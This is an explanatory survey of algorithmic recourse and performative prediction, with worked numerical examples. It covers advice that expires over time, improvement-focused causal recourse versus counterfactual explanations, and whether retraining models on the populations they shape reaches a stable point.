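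### Advice that expires while someone is carrying it out

Advice can fail even if the institution never retrains its model, because the applicant's circumstances change while she follows it. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*. Suppose the applicant with £1,000 takes two years to save the extra £1,000, while rising living costs use up £300 of her original savings each year. She does everything the lender recommended and reapplies with £1,400, which is still too little. New advice may not help, since it would also take time to follow.

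A margin of £600 would have been enough in this case. But De Toni and colleagues prove that, for any fixed margin, some combination of trend and delay will make it too small. They propose choosing the margin from a forecast instead. Their method predicts a range of situations the applicant could be in when she finishes, then looks for advice that works across that range.

De Toni and colleagues tested the forecasting method by adding trends to simulations based on real data. In the loan simulation, the ordinary robust methods did better at first, with up to 92% of their advice valid compared with 82% for the forecasting method. Ten time steps later the forecasting method led by 89% to 65%, and after fifty steps by 72% to 39%, though its results varied widely between runs. It led partly because it recommended changing income, the feature with the trend, which the other methods tended not to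 change. In a simulation of reoffending, the forecast underestimated the trend, and by the end the best ordinary method was ahead by 87% to 78%. De Toni and colleagues could not test the method on people who had reapplied for loans, because banks rarely release such records.

### When the advice causes the update

The main objection to robust recourse, which König and colleagues raise, is that it treats the shift as external when the advice itself may be the cause. Every experiment described above fits this description. The records were corrected, the years passed or the researchers altered the data, but nobody's response to the advice affected the second model. (Altmeyer and colleagues' ClaPROAR, which borrows from ROAR, instead tries to limit how far the advice moves the model.)

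Defenders of robust recourse can reply that ROAR's formula covers every model within the limit, whatever caused the change, so a wide enough limit would also cover shifts caused by people acting on the advice. For example, if borrowers start taking short-term loans from relatives to inflate their savings, and the weight on savings falls from 0.5 to 0.3, an applicant with £3,333 is still accepted.

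This reply is correct as long as the feature keeps some of its weight, but the changes required of the applicant soon become large. To be protected against a fall in the weight to 0.1, she has to add nine times as much to her savings as the current model requires. Kyaw and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. In one setting on the German credit data, raising the limit on how much each weight can change from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the best possible price from 0.16 to 0.62. Upadhyay and colleagues chose their limit for updates that are "small (and not drastic)", but a feature that thousands of people have learned to fake may lose much of its value in a single update.

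If the feature's weight falls to zero, no margin can help, because £10,000 of savings earns the same score as £1,000. If the weight becomes negative, the extra savings lower her score. Kayastha and colleagues' proof shows more generally that when an applicant's value on a feature is already zero or higher and the feature's positive weight is smaller than the limit, the best robust advice never includes raising that value. Widening the limit therefore removes features from the advice one by one, until there may be nothing left to recommend. In the hiring example, the quiet applicants could not add a margin at all, because the company recorded activity only as high or low.

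A margin can also change the shift it is meant to withstand. If the lender tells everyone to save £2,500 instead of £2,000, people who inflate their savings will aim for £2,500. The next model will then learn from many unreliable borrowers at that level, including some who would otherwise have stopped at £2,000. The higher target might discourage some people, which would make the shift smaller, but none of these experiments measured that effect.

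A single limit for all the weights can direct people towards the wrong feature. Suppose a company gives 0.5 points for each unit of coding activity and 0.3 points for each year of training, and scripts are about to make activity worthless while training keeps its value. With a limit of 0.4, the lowest possible weights are 0.1 for activity and −0.1 for training. The robust advice is then to increase activity a great deal and ignore training, which is the opposite of what would work. With a limit of 0.5, the method recommends neither.

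The company could avoid this by setting a wide limit for activity and a narrow one for training. Kayastha and colleagues propose a similar idea, forecasting the next model from the effects of the advice, although they did not try it and note that people may not follow advice exactly. In either case, the company would need to know which features will still predict skill when many people change them, so it would have to find out why each feature predicts skill.

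## The view that only changes improving the real outcome should be recommended

A feature can still predict an outcome after many people change it, as long as the change also produces that outcome. Some researchers therefore think that an institution should recommend only changes that make applicants better qualified.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, introduced the first recourse method with this aim. They argued that if an institution recommends gaming and promises to accept everyone who follows the advice, it commits itself to wrong decisions. Without that promise, applicants may put effort into a change that does not count under the next model. People who have really become qualified do not need a promise, because any accurate model should accept them.

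König and colleagues give the example of a hospital that admits visitors who are probably free of Covid. Half of the visitors are vaccinated, and 91% of these are free of the disease, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Symptoms correctly indicate whether a visitor has Covid 95% of the time. The hospital's model admits everyone without symptoms, so the easiest advice for a rejected visitor to follow is to suppress the symptoms with cough drops, which does not cure the disease. König and colleagues then refitted the model on equal numbers of records from before and after visitors took this advice. The new model rejected all unvaccinated visitors, with or without symptoms. The advice now worked only for people who were already vaccinated, about 13% of those who had received it.

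### Three ways of choosing advice

In 2025, König and colleagues compared this method with two others. All three look for the change that takes the least effort, but they differ in the conditions the change must meet. In the table, r is the adviser's target success rate.

| Method | What it searches for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | New features x′ | The model accepts x′ |
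| Causal recourse | An action | Given her current features, the model accepts the applicant after the action with probability at least r |
| Improvement-focused recourse | An action | Given her current features, the applicant is qualified after the action with probability at least r |

Causal recourse, which Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues developed, accounts for an action's side effects on other features, such as a new job resetting an applicant's length of employment. But it still aims to change the model's decision, so it will recommend cough drops if they are the easiest way to get a favorable one. Improvement-focused recourse aims to improve the true outcome, and its condition for recommending an action does not involve the model.

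This raises the question of whether the model will recognise the improvement. In 2022, König and colleagues answered it with a lower bound. Suppose an action gives people like the applicant a chance γ of being qualified, and the model's average score for those who take it is also γ. The chance that the model accepts her is then at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t),

where t is the acceptance threshold. The bound follows because accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, which limits how many rejections are compatible with an average of γ. With a threshold of 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, but a 75% chance of improvement guarantees only 50%.

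The method has two versions. The individualised version uses everything in the applicant's record and needs a full causal model, with an equation for how each variable arises from its causes. The subpopulation version needs only a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which others. It estimates the average effect of an action among people who match the applicant on the features that the action cannot alter. For this version, an ideal model's average score does equal γ, as long as no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables.

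The two numbers can differ for the individualised version because the applicant's old record may contain information that her new one lacks. König and colleagues suggest that the institution use both records together to score people who followed advice.

Improvement-focused advice doesn't explain why the model rejected someone, and König and colleagues do not present it as a substitute for such an explanation. They imagine a woman whom a model keeps out of an event because it associates her country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would not reveal the reason, so she would need an explanation of the model itself to contest the decision.

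### When advice survives its own effects

The 2022 argument assumed that an accurate model would go on rewarding real improvement. In 2025, König and colleagues examined when this is true. They describe the data for retraining as a mixture:

α · P(X, Y) + (1 − α) · P(X′, Y′ | rejected).

X and Y are the features and outcomes before the advice, while X′ and Y′ are the features and outcomes of the rejected applicants after they follow it. The weight α is the share of old data. Advice is performatively valid if the retrained model accepts every combination of features that the original model accepted, whatever the value of α.

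This standard is demanding. In the hiring example, the advice to raise coding activity still worked when half of the quiet applicants ran a script, but it is not performatively valid. Only 20% of the script users are skilled, so a model trained on them alone would reject active applicants. The advice to take the programming course that left 30% of its students skilled also fails, because it kept working only while the original 400 active applicants were still in the data. The course that made 80% of its students skilled passes.

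The definition also assumes that the retrained model is the best possible one for its data, that the threshold does not change, and that the company learns the true outcome for everyone, including the people it rejected.

König and colleagues' central result is that advice is performatively valid if, once a person's new features are known, knowing what action she took doesn't help predict the outcome. The people who now have a given combination of features that the original model accepted fall into two groups. Some had it all along, and they are as likely to be qualified as before. Others reached it by following advice. The retrained model's score for that combination is the average of the two groups' rates of qualification, weighted by their size. The score stays the same if the rates are equal. Otherwise it changes, but it may rise, or it may not fall far enough to cross the threshold.

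They then prove that, without unrecorded common causes, the action can be informative only if it changes an effect feature or if an effect feature influenced who received the advice or what it recommended.

### Advice that changes an effect feature

Suppose two applicants have equally busy GitHub accounts, and an employer learns that a script produced one applicant's activity. The employer should consider that applicant less likely to be skilled than the other. Knowing about the action improves the prediction of skill, so the condition for validity fails.

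König and colleagues work this out for a closed psychiatric facility that decides whether a patient may spend the day outside. The facility knows the patient's general score, x_C, which is a cause of how safe she is today. It also has the result of a short examination, x_E, which is an effect. The model is

safety today = x_C + chance, and x_E = safety today + chance,

where x_C and the two chance terms are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The patient is safe if her safety today is at least zero. (König and colleagues call this variable risk, but in their formulas high values are favourable.) The probability that she is safe is

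Φ((x_C + x_E) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With a threshold of 50%, the decision boundary is the line x_C = −x_E.

A patient with x_C = −1 and x_E = 0.2 has a 29% chance of being safe, so the facility rejects her. It tells her which answers would have raised her examination score to 1. She gives them the next time, and the model scores her at exactly 50%, which is enough for release. But rehearsed answers carry no information about her state, so her chance of being safe given her general score alone is Φ(−1), or 16%. After retraining, the score for her features is a weighted average of 50% for patients who answered spontaneously and 16% for those who rehearsed. This average is below 50%, so the new model rejects her.

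By contrast, a rejected patient with x_C = 0.5 has a 69% chance of being safe after rehearsing, and the retrained model accepts her. As rehearsed answers fill the data, the examination counts for less and the boundary moves from x_C = −x_E towards x_C = 0. The retrained model again rejects all the patients who followed the advice and have a negative general score. Under the stated distributions, they make up about 80% of everyone who followed it.

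### How advice about a cause can fail

Recommending only changes to causes can also fail, as König and colleagues' other example shows. In this version of the hiring problem, half of the applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has an unrecorded level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. The degree is therefore a cause of being qualified, though a weak one. Everyone with a degree has an active GitHub account, but among those without a degree, only the qualified do.

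The company uses a threshold of 50%. It accepts all degree holders, of whom 55% are qualified, and all applicants with an active account but no degree, who are all qualified. It rejects applicants with neither a degree nor an active account and advises them to get a degree.

The rejected applicants all have autonomy of 0.55 or less. A degree lowers the requirement to 0.45, so it helps only those between 0.45 and 0.55, or about 18% (0.10/0.55) of the people who follow the advice. Once they have degrees, their accounts are active too, and their records look exactly like those of other degree holders.

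Now suppose that records from after the advice make up 20% of the training data. Half of the old records and all of the new ones belong to degree holders, so the qualified share of degree holders is

(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 43%.

The retrained model rejects all degree holders, including those who had a degree from the start. König and colleagues give a figure of 48%, because they apply the 80–20 split to degree holders alone instead of to the whole data set. Both figures are below the 50% threshold. Under their definition of the mixture, degree holders drop below the threshold once the new records exceed about 7% of the data.

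The advice fails because of how the company chose the people to advise. By rejecting applicants without GitHub activity, it selected people with low autonomy, but once they followed the advice, their records no longer showed this. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's proof that people's responses leave P(Y | X) unchanged does not apply here, because it covers models that use only causes of the outcome.

Improvement-focused recourse might not give this advice. The individualised version would estimate the applicant's chance of becoming qualified at 18% and look for an action with a better chance. The subpopulation version might make the mistake, since it would calculate that 55% of all people are qualified if they have a degree. Even the individualised version can sometimes make this kind of mistake, because its target is an average over the different records that a person might end up with.

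### Conditions that make advice about causes safe

König and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough to make advice that leaves effect features alone performatively valid. One is that the unrecorded influences on the outcome and on the effect features take new values after the advice, independent of the old ones. In the psychiatric example, these influences could be the weather and the choice of examination questions. An old examination result, which was affected by last week's weather, then gives no information about today's.

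The other condition covers influences that stay the same, such as a person's autonomy. Advice about causes is then safe if the new features carry as much information about these influences as the old ones did. In the equations for the patient, x_E − x_C always equals the sum of the two chance terms. If therapy raises her general score by 1.5 and the chance terms do not change, her examination score also rises by 1.5 and the difference stays the same. Her old record therefore adds nothing to her new one. König and colleagues show that this holds whenever the relationships are linear and the unrecorded influences are additive, and also in a similar class of models where those influences are multiplied. It does not hold in the degree example, because a degree makes every account active, so GitHub activity no longer indicates anything about autonomy.

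Many real cases probably fall between these conditions. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a student who fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later with the same ability but different sleep and stress. Neither of König and colleagues' guarantees covers a case like this, where some factors stay the same and others change. Students who fail at first and then match the scores of those who passed the first time are probably a little less able on average, so the first result still helps to predict ability.

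### What the simulations found

König and colleagues tested the three methods in five artificial settings and one that used data on college students' first-year grades. Each setting had one cause feature and one effect feature, and the unrecorded influences stayed the same after the advice. They generated advice for 5,000 rejected applicants in each artificial setting and 1,000 in the college setting, and assumed that everyone followed it perfectly. They retrained the model on half of these people and tested it on the other half. The table shows by how many percentage points the acceptance rate for people who followed the advice fell when the retrained model replaced the original one. It gives results for the individualised versions of the two causal methods.

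| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, influences added | 94 | 93 | 0 |
| Linear, influences multiplied | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, influences added | 88 | 87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, influences multiplied | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Cubic | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| College grades | 81 | 81 | 0 |

The first two settings and the college setting meet the condition for influences that stay the same. The other three do not, so improvement-focused recourse did better there than the theory guarantees. In the cubic setting, its advice changed the relationship between features and outcomes in the applicants' favour, raising the chance of being qualified at given features by 21 points on average. In the fourth row, following counterfactual explanations lowered the chance of being qualified by 16 points on average but rarely took anyone below the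 threshold, so a shift does not always make the advice fail.

The paper is inconsistent about how much new data the retrained model used. In its formula, α is the share of old data, but the description of the experiments gives α = 1/3 as the share of data from after the advice. According to the appendix, the researchers combined the new records of people who had followed the advice with the same people's old records and an equal number of records from accepted applicants. One third of the data was therefore new, which corresponds to α = 2/3 in the formula.

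König and colleagues deliberately made effect features easier to change than causes, so that the methods would give different advice. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse then recommended changing the effect, while improvement-focused recourse recommended changing the cause. The large falls in the table therefore show what can happen when advice targets effects, not how often ordinary advice does so. Where the cause is easier to change, causal recourse may recommend changing it too. The researchers also simulated the college applicants, using a linear causal model fitted to the students' records, so no student received or followed any advice.

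König and colleagues nevertheless caution against standard counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, and argue for recommending changes only to causes of the outcome. Their theory supports the warning about features that are effects of the outcome. The harm these methods do in practice depends on how hard the changes really are to make and how many people follow the advice, and the experiments measured neither.

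### What real improvement costs the applicant

Becoming qualified can take much more effort than appearing qualified. In their 2022 experiments, König and colleagues recorded how much effort each method's advice required, the share of people it made qualified and the share that refitted models accepted. The table gives the results for the individualised methods with a target of 95%. Effort is in arbitrary units, so it can be compared only within a row.

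| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 41% qualified, 60% accepted, cost 3.08 | 49% qualified, 67% accepted, cost 2.44 | 95% qualified, 99% accepted, cost 4.08 |
| Three features, one an effect | 17% qualified, 67% accepted, cost 2.28 | 23% qualified, 73% accepted, cost 2.18 | 96% qualified, 98% accepted, cost 3.32 |
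| Programming skill | 0% qualified, 76% accepted, cost 1.34 | 0% qualified, 66% accepted, cost 0.11 | 98% qualified, 98% accepted, cost 11.23 |
| Covid screening | 0% qualified, 100% accepted, cost 0.60 | 0% qualified, 99% accepted, cost 0.54 | 95% qualified, 95% accepted, cost 1.97 |

In the programming setting, causal recourse recommended that applicants polish their GitHub profiles, while improvement-focused recourse recommended that they get a degree or more experience. The second recommendation was assigned about 100 times as much effort. König and colleagues chose the effort values themselves, so this ratio is only an illustration, but few people would doubt that getting a degree takes more effort than polishing a profile.

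The Covid row shows that advice to game a model can be the safer choice for an applicant. Refitted models accepted nearly everyone who had suppressed their symptoms and somewhat fewer of those who had really lowered their risk. The models were refitted on data from before anyone acted, so the test covered ordinary differences between models but not the shift that the advice itself causes. This matches the situation of someone who reapplies before many others have followed the same advice. For her, cough drops are cheap and effective, but gaming the model harms later applicants and the hospital.

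An adviser who wants to protect the system may therefore give an individual worse advice than a friend would. König and colleagues reply that improvement is in the applicant's interest too, because she can rely on it for longer. This argument is convincing for a job she will have to do well, or a loan she would otherwise struggle to repay. It is weaker when she is already qualified and the model wrongly predicts that she isn't, because she then needs only to be recognised as qualified. König and colleagues also accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

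### What it costs the institution

An institution can stop recommending changes to effect features without altering its model. The failure in the degree example is harder to prevent, because the model's use of GitHub activity caused it. Unless one of the two conditions above holds, the only remedy König and colleagues guarantee is a model that ignores effect features, and such a model may be much less accurate.

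In the degree example, a model that used only degrees would accept degree holders and reject everyone else. Its advice to get a degree would remain valid, because everyone without a degree would receive it and 55% of them would be qualified after following it. But the share of correct decisions would fall from about 78% to 55%, and the company would reject skilled people without degrees whom it now recognises by their GitHub accounts. For this reason, the 2022 paper proposed changing the advice and leaving useful effect features in the model.

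That compromise has a gap, because König and colleagues' guarantees cover only the changes that people make on the institution's advice. If GitHub activity still raises the score, applicants who learn this from another source still have the same reason to run a script.

### Learning causes from the people who followed advice

The most serious practical objection is that institutions rarely know which features are causes. König and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs are seldom available and that it is hard to test whether unrecorded factors influence several variables at once. Later work has not removed the problem. Avasarala and colleagues combine causal advice with repeated retraining to look for a stable model, but they take the causal graph as given. For their data on Taiwanese credit card clients, they drew a graph over six features and estimated the strength of each arrow with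 regression, which would produce an estimate even if an arrow pointed the wrong way.

Even a correct graph may not show what an action will do for a particular person. Plečko and colleagues prove this with two models that ordinary data cannot tell apart. Their example is abstract, but suppose it describes a training course and a test with a pass mark of 1, where the average score without the course is 0. In one model, the course adds 1 point to everyone's score. In the other, it also raises the average by 1 point but reverses each person's deviation from the average, so people who would have scored above average without the course score below average with it. Because the deviations are symmetric around zero, the models agree on the distribution of scores both with the course and without it, and even a randomised experiment could not distinguish them. But an applicant who would score 0.5 without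 the course would score 1.5 with it in the first model and pass, and 0.5 in the second and fail.

Records of the same people before and after the course would make it possible to distinguish the two models. An institution that gives advice can collect these pairs of records when people reapply, and Plečko and colleagues developed methods for learning from them.

The main difficulty is that a second attempt can turn out differently for reasons unrelated to the advice. In their exam example, a student who skipped office hours scored 0 and needs 1 to pass. If she attends office hours before the second attempt, which adds 1 point, her chance of passing is 50%. On the same assumptions, her chance would be 29% if she changed nothing, because her sleep and stress will be different. An institution that credited its advice with every pass would greatly overestimate how much the advice helped.

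If conditions at the second attempt follow the same distribution as at the first, old records show how scores are distributed among people who attend office hours, but not how closely a person's rank before the advice is related to her rank afterwards. Plečko and colleagues describe this link by a single number, which is 1 if everyone keeps her rank and 0 if the two ranks are unrelated. They estimate it from a fairly small number of people who followed the advice, and test whether one number is enough to describe the link.

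If conditions change, for example because students are more stressed the second time, old records no longer give the right distribution. The institution then needs data from many more people who have followed the advice, and it predicts their new values from their old and new features together. Plečko and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with enough data, including the old record reduces the variance of the prediction error by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's unexplained deviations before and after the advice. If the correlation is 0.8, including the old record reduces this variance by 64%.

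The researchers tested the methods on records of 10,459 applicants for home equity loans. The records do not include people who followed advice, so the researchers fitted a causal model and used it to simulate such people. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 simulated people who had followed advice, the test could detect when the simple description was wrong. In those cases, the method that used old and new features together came closest to the true results. The methods work when the assumed graph is correct, but nobody has yet tried them on real people who followed advice.

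Such data would also come only from rejected people, because only they receive advice. The institution would learn nothing about what the same actions would do for people it accepted. This matters after retraining, when the new model may reject people unlike any who have followed advice before.

Only some rejected applicants will follow the advice. Plečko and colleagues can correct for this by reweighting the data, if the decision to follow the advice depends only on recorded features and every type of rejected applicant has some chance of following it. They leave open what to do when the decision depends on something unrecorded. For example, if the most determined applicants are the ones who finish a degree, their results will make the degree look more useful than it would be for the next person who receives the same advice.

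## The view that models should be retrained to a stable point

Even if an institution recommends only real improvement, applicants can find out from other sources which features raise their scores. Some researchers therefore assume that people will always respond to a model, and want the institution to fit it to the population that its use creates. If the model fits that population as well as possible, retraining leaves it unchanged, and an explanation of it stays accurate.

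In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues treated retraining as a process that can settle down, and worked out the mathematics of when it does. Model owners often see retraining instead as chasing a moving target.

### Stable and optimal models

The theory starts from the induced distribution, D(θ). This is the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once an institution uses a model with weights θ. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures the model's error on a person z. The model's average loss on the population it produces is its performative risk:

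PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over the people z in D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. To find one, the institution has to compare models that would each produce a different population. A performatively stable model only has to be the best model for the population it produces. In symbols, θ* is stable if no other θ has a lower average loss on D(θ*).

Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model can differ from the optimal one, using a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic applies to a lender with two types of customer, 70% and 30% of whom would repay if scores had no effect. Suppose a high score brings better terms, which make repayment easier. Each point of score above 50% adds 0.2 points to the true repayment rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2. A model that scores the two types at 75% and 25% is stable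 because they then repay at those rates. The optimal model scores them at 83% and 17%, although 77% and 23% repay. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated scores push customers closer to certain repayment or certain default, which makes them easier to predict.

An institution that wants its explanations to last would prefer the stable model. Retraining the optimal model on the data it produced would give a different model, with scores of 77% and 23%.

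### When retraining settles

In repeated risk minimisation, the institution uses a model until people have responded, finds the model with the lowest loss on the new data, deploys it and repeats the cycle. Repeated gradient descent works the same way, except that each round adjusts the weights by only one step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimisation reaches a unique stable model if people's responses are weak relative to the curvature of the loss. The condition is

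ε < γ / β.

If the weights of two models differ by a distance of 1, the populations they produce differ by at most ε, measured by the average distance records must move to turn one population into the other. The curvature γ is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the best fit, and β limits how much a change in a person's record can alter the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

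Perdomo and colleagues showed that the condition cannot be weakened. If the data respond to the model any more strongly than the condition allows, or if the loss has too little curvature, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

### An example that settles and one that does not

Suppose a company scores applicants on a single feature x, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the true outcome y equals x. The score is wx, and the company chooses the weight w that minimises the squared error. On the original data, w = 1 fits perfectly. Everyone then raises x by s times the current weight, without changing y, so s measures how strongly people respond. The best weight for the new data is

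w_next = (average of x(x + sw)) / (average of (x + sw)²) = 1 / (1 + s²w²).

| Times retrained | Weight if s = 1 | Weight if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| In the long run | 0.68 | 0.87 and 0.13 in turn |

When s = 1, the swings shrink and the weight settles near 0.68. When s = 3, a high weight leads people to inflate the feature so much that the next model gives it almost no weight. People then make little effort to change it, so it becomes informative again and the following model gives it a high weight. Each published weight describes the model that the company is about to replace, so an applicant who learns that the feature has a weight of 0.87 reapplies under a model that gives it 0.13. The change from settling to alternating happens at s = 2.

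A stable weight also exists when s = 3, at about 0.40, but full retraining overshoots it every time. If the company moved the weight only halfway to the newly fitted value each time, the weight would go from 1 to 0.55, 0.41 and then 0.40. Gradient descent with small enough steps can succeed for the same reason.

The example depends on the model having no intercept, a constant added to every score. With an intercept, the company could subtract the uniform shift from everyone's score and keep the weight at 1. The explanation of the weight would remain true, but applicants would gain nothing from their effort because the intercept would cancel the increase in their scores. An intercept helps less when some people respond more than others. If the size of a person's response is unrelated to her original x, the formula above holds even with an intercept, provided s stands for the standard deviation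 of the responses per unit of weight.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people. The simulated borrowers manipulated three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Repeated risk minimisation settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly, but did not settle when they responded strongly. Gradient descent also settled when the responses were weak, although none of the response strengths tested met the stricter condition for it in their theory.

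### When there is no stable model

Acceptance thresholds can rule out a stable model. In the hiring example, suppose all 600 quiet applicants run the activity script whenever the company invites active applicants, and nobody runs it otherwise. The retrained model then rejects the active group, so people stop running the script and activity indicates skill again. The next model invites active applicants, and the cycle repeats.

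Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that thresholds often make a population's response jump, which breaks the assumption that similar models produce similar populations. They give the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students' chances of graduating jump at the predicted score below which schools offer extra help. Even when responses are smooth, if they are strong, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method.

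A small update to a model can also cause a large response from the people who supervise it. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, noted in *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* that an update that makes a model more accurate may also contradict its supervisors' expectations. The supervisors may then stop trusting the model and make all the decisions themselves.

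Farina and Perdomo avoid these problems by letting the institution choose at random among several models. The institution updates its model with a method that guarantees an average error close to that of the best single model in hindsight, then draws at random from all the models it has produced. They prove that this mixture is nearly stable however people respond, because no single model would have done much better on the data that the mixture generated. Common methods provide this guarantee, including gradient descent and, for some losses, retraining on all the data collected so far. In the one-feature example with s = 3, counting every past batch of data equally also brings the company gradually to the stable weight of 0.40.

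Randomising solves the institution's problem better than it solves the applicant's. Two people with the same record could receive different decisions on the same day, and an explanation of the model used to reject an applicant may not describe the model used for her next application.

### Adding recourse and its causal effects

In most of this theory, people respond on their own initiative. Avasarala and colleagues applied it to responses that the institution itself recommends. Their lender uses a linear score with weights w, and recommends the action a that maximises

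(increase in score from a) − (1/κ) · aᵀCa.

The matrix C sets the cost of changing each feature, and κ is the response strength, with a higher value making every change cheaper. Since costs rise with the square of the change, the best action has a simple formula:

a = (κ/2) · C⁻¹Gw.

The matrix G contains the total effect of each feature on all the others. In the equations behind the loan data, an extra unit of education adds 0.5 to income, and each unit of income adds 1.5 to savings, so the extra unit of education also raises savings by 0.75. Another matrix contains each feature's total effect on the true outcome, so the framework can include both gaming and improvement.

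The weights now have two roles, because they turn features into a score and also determine how far people move. This makes the search for an optimal model non-convex, meaning that the loss can have several valleys and a search that only goes downhill may stop in the wrong one. Avasarala and colleagues prove this with a single person whose feature is 0 and whose outcome is 1. If she follows the advice, both rise by w. Her score is then w² and her outcome is 1 + w, so the squared error is

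(w² − w − 1)².

The error is zero at w ≈ 1.62 and again at w ≈ −0.62, with a hump in between. Both weights are also stable, but they have opposite effects on the person. The first leads her to raise her outcome from 1 to 2.62. The second rewards a lower value of the feature, and following the advice reduces her outcome to 0.38. Each model predicts the result perfectly, so neither accuracy nor stability gives a reason to prefer the one that helps her. (In this case, repeated retraining would lead to the first from almost any starting weight.)

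Because optimal models are hard to find, Avasarala and colleagues look for stable ones. They prove that repeated risk minimisation, given enough data in each round, comes as close as desired to a stable model if

κ < γ / (βΛ),

where Λ is larger when features have strong effects on one another and when changes are cheap. Strong effects on the true outcome increase Λ too. Advice that brings real improvement can therefore make the condition harder to meet, since it also moves the data.

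They tested the method on an artificial loan data set with seven features, including education, income and savings, and on the records of Taiwanese credit card clients. On the loan data, repeated risk minimisation settled quickly when responses were weak but did not settle at response strengths of 5, 10 and 15. On the Taiwanese data, it settled within a few rounds at every strength tested. Gradient descent made steady progress on both data sets, though it did not always reach their strict stopping point.

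The theory guaranteed convergence only for strengths up to about 10⁻⁸, because it relies on a worst-case estimate of how sharply the loss can change. It therefore gives almost no information about the strengths at which retraining worked in practice, and a lender could not use the condition to predict whether its own retraining would settle.

The stable models were close to the best ones the researchers found by random search, but two simplifications limit what this implies for real lending. First, the researchers replaced the recorded defaults in the Taiwanese data with probabilities from a logistic regression on the same six features, so the "true" outcomes followed a smooth formula. Second, all applicants receive the same advice regardless of their features, even those with high scores, and everyone's record moves by the same amount. The score has no intercept, and adding an ordinary one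 would absorb this uniform shift, as in the one-feature example. The failures at high response strengths may therefore not carry over to a lender whose model has an intercept. Lenders whose applicants respond unequally could also face instability that these tests did not cover.

### Explanations given before the model is stable

Explanations that an institution gives after its model becomes stable remain accurate when people act on them, but earlier explanations may not. In the one-feature example with s = 1, the first applicants learn that the feature has a weight of 1.00, but the next model gives it a weight of 0.50. The company must retrain six times before the weight stays within 0.02 of its final value. If people need a year to respond to each model, this takes six years, and the method does not compensate people who relied on the early explanations.

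An institution could avoid this by simulating the loop and publishing only the final model. Avasarala and colleagues' algorithms would allow such a simulation because they calculate people's responses from a causal graph. The final model would be stable only to the extent that the graph and the assumed costs are accurate.

The alternative is to learn from real responses, which is slow. Borrowers may take years to adjust to a new model, and the lender may wait years more to see who defaults. Gradient descent doesn't shorten the process, because it needs a new response to each small step. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated risk minimisation practical only when an institution can simulate responses with few resources. They know of no solution for an institution that depends on real responses, and they found no data set that records how a real population reacted to a range of models.

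The basic theory also assumes that a model always produces the same population, no matter when the institution uses it. But someone who earned a degree because of an old model still has the degree under the new one. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the population's past matters, and retraining can still reach a stable point in them if people's responses are weak enough. Even then, a recession can move the stable point and make explanations of the old model outdated.

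A trial on part of the population may not show how everyone else will respond. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, studied the worst case, in which people in the trial behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. They proved upper limits on the resulting gap in error and calculated one for German employment records from 1975 to 2017, with job centres using predictions to assign training. The limit rose as more people received training, so the more the predictions changed the population, the less sure the job centres could be of what they had learned about it. The actual gap may be much smaller than the limit.

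Lenders face a further difficulty because they see whether people repay only if they accept them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on accepted people alone can produce a model arbitrarily far from the stable one.

### Whether a stable model is accurate and fair

Stability does not guarantee the lowest error. In the one-feature example with s = 1, the stable weight of 0.68 has an average squared error of 0.318 on the population it produces, while the optimal weight of 0.59 has an error of 0.289. Failing to settle adds much more error. With s = 3, the alternating weights have an average error of 3, compared with 1 for a model that ignores the feature.

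Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when responses to the model are weak. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal and give conditions under which an institution can search for the optimal model directly. That search would lower the error, but retraining might later replace the optimal model and its explanations.

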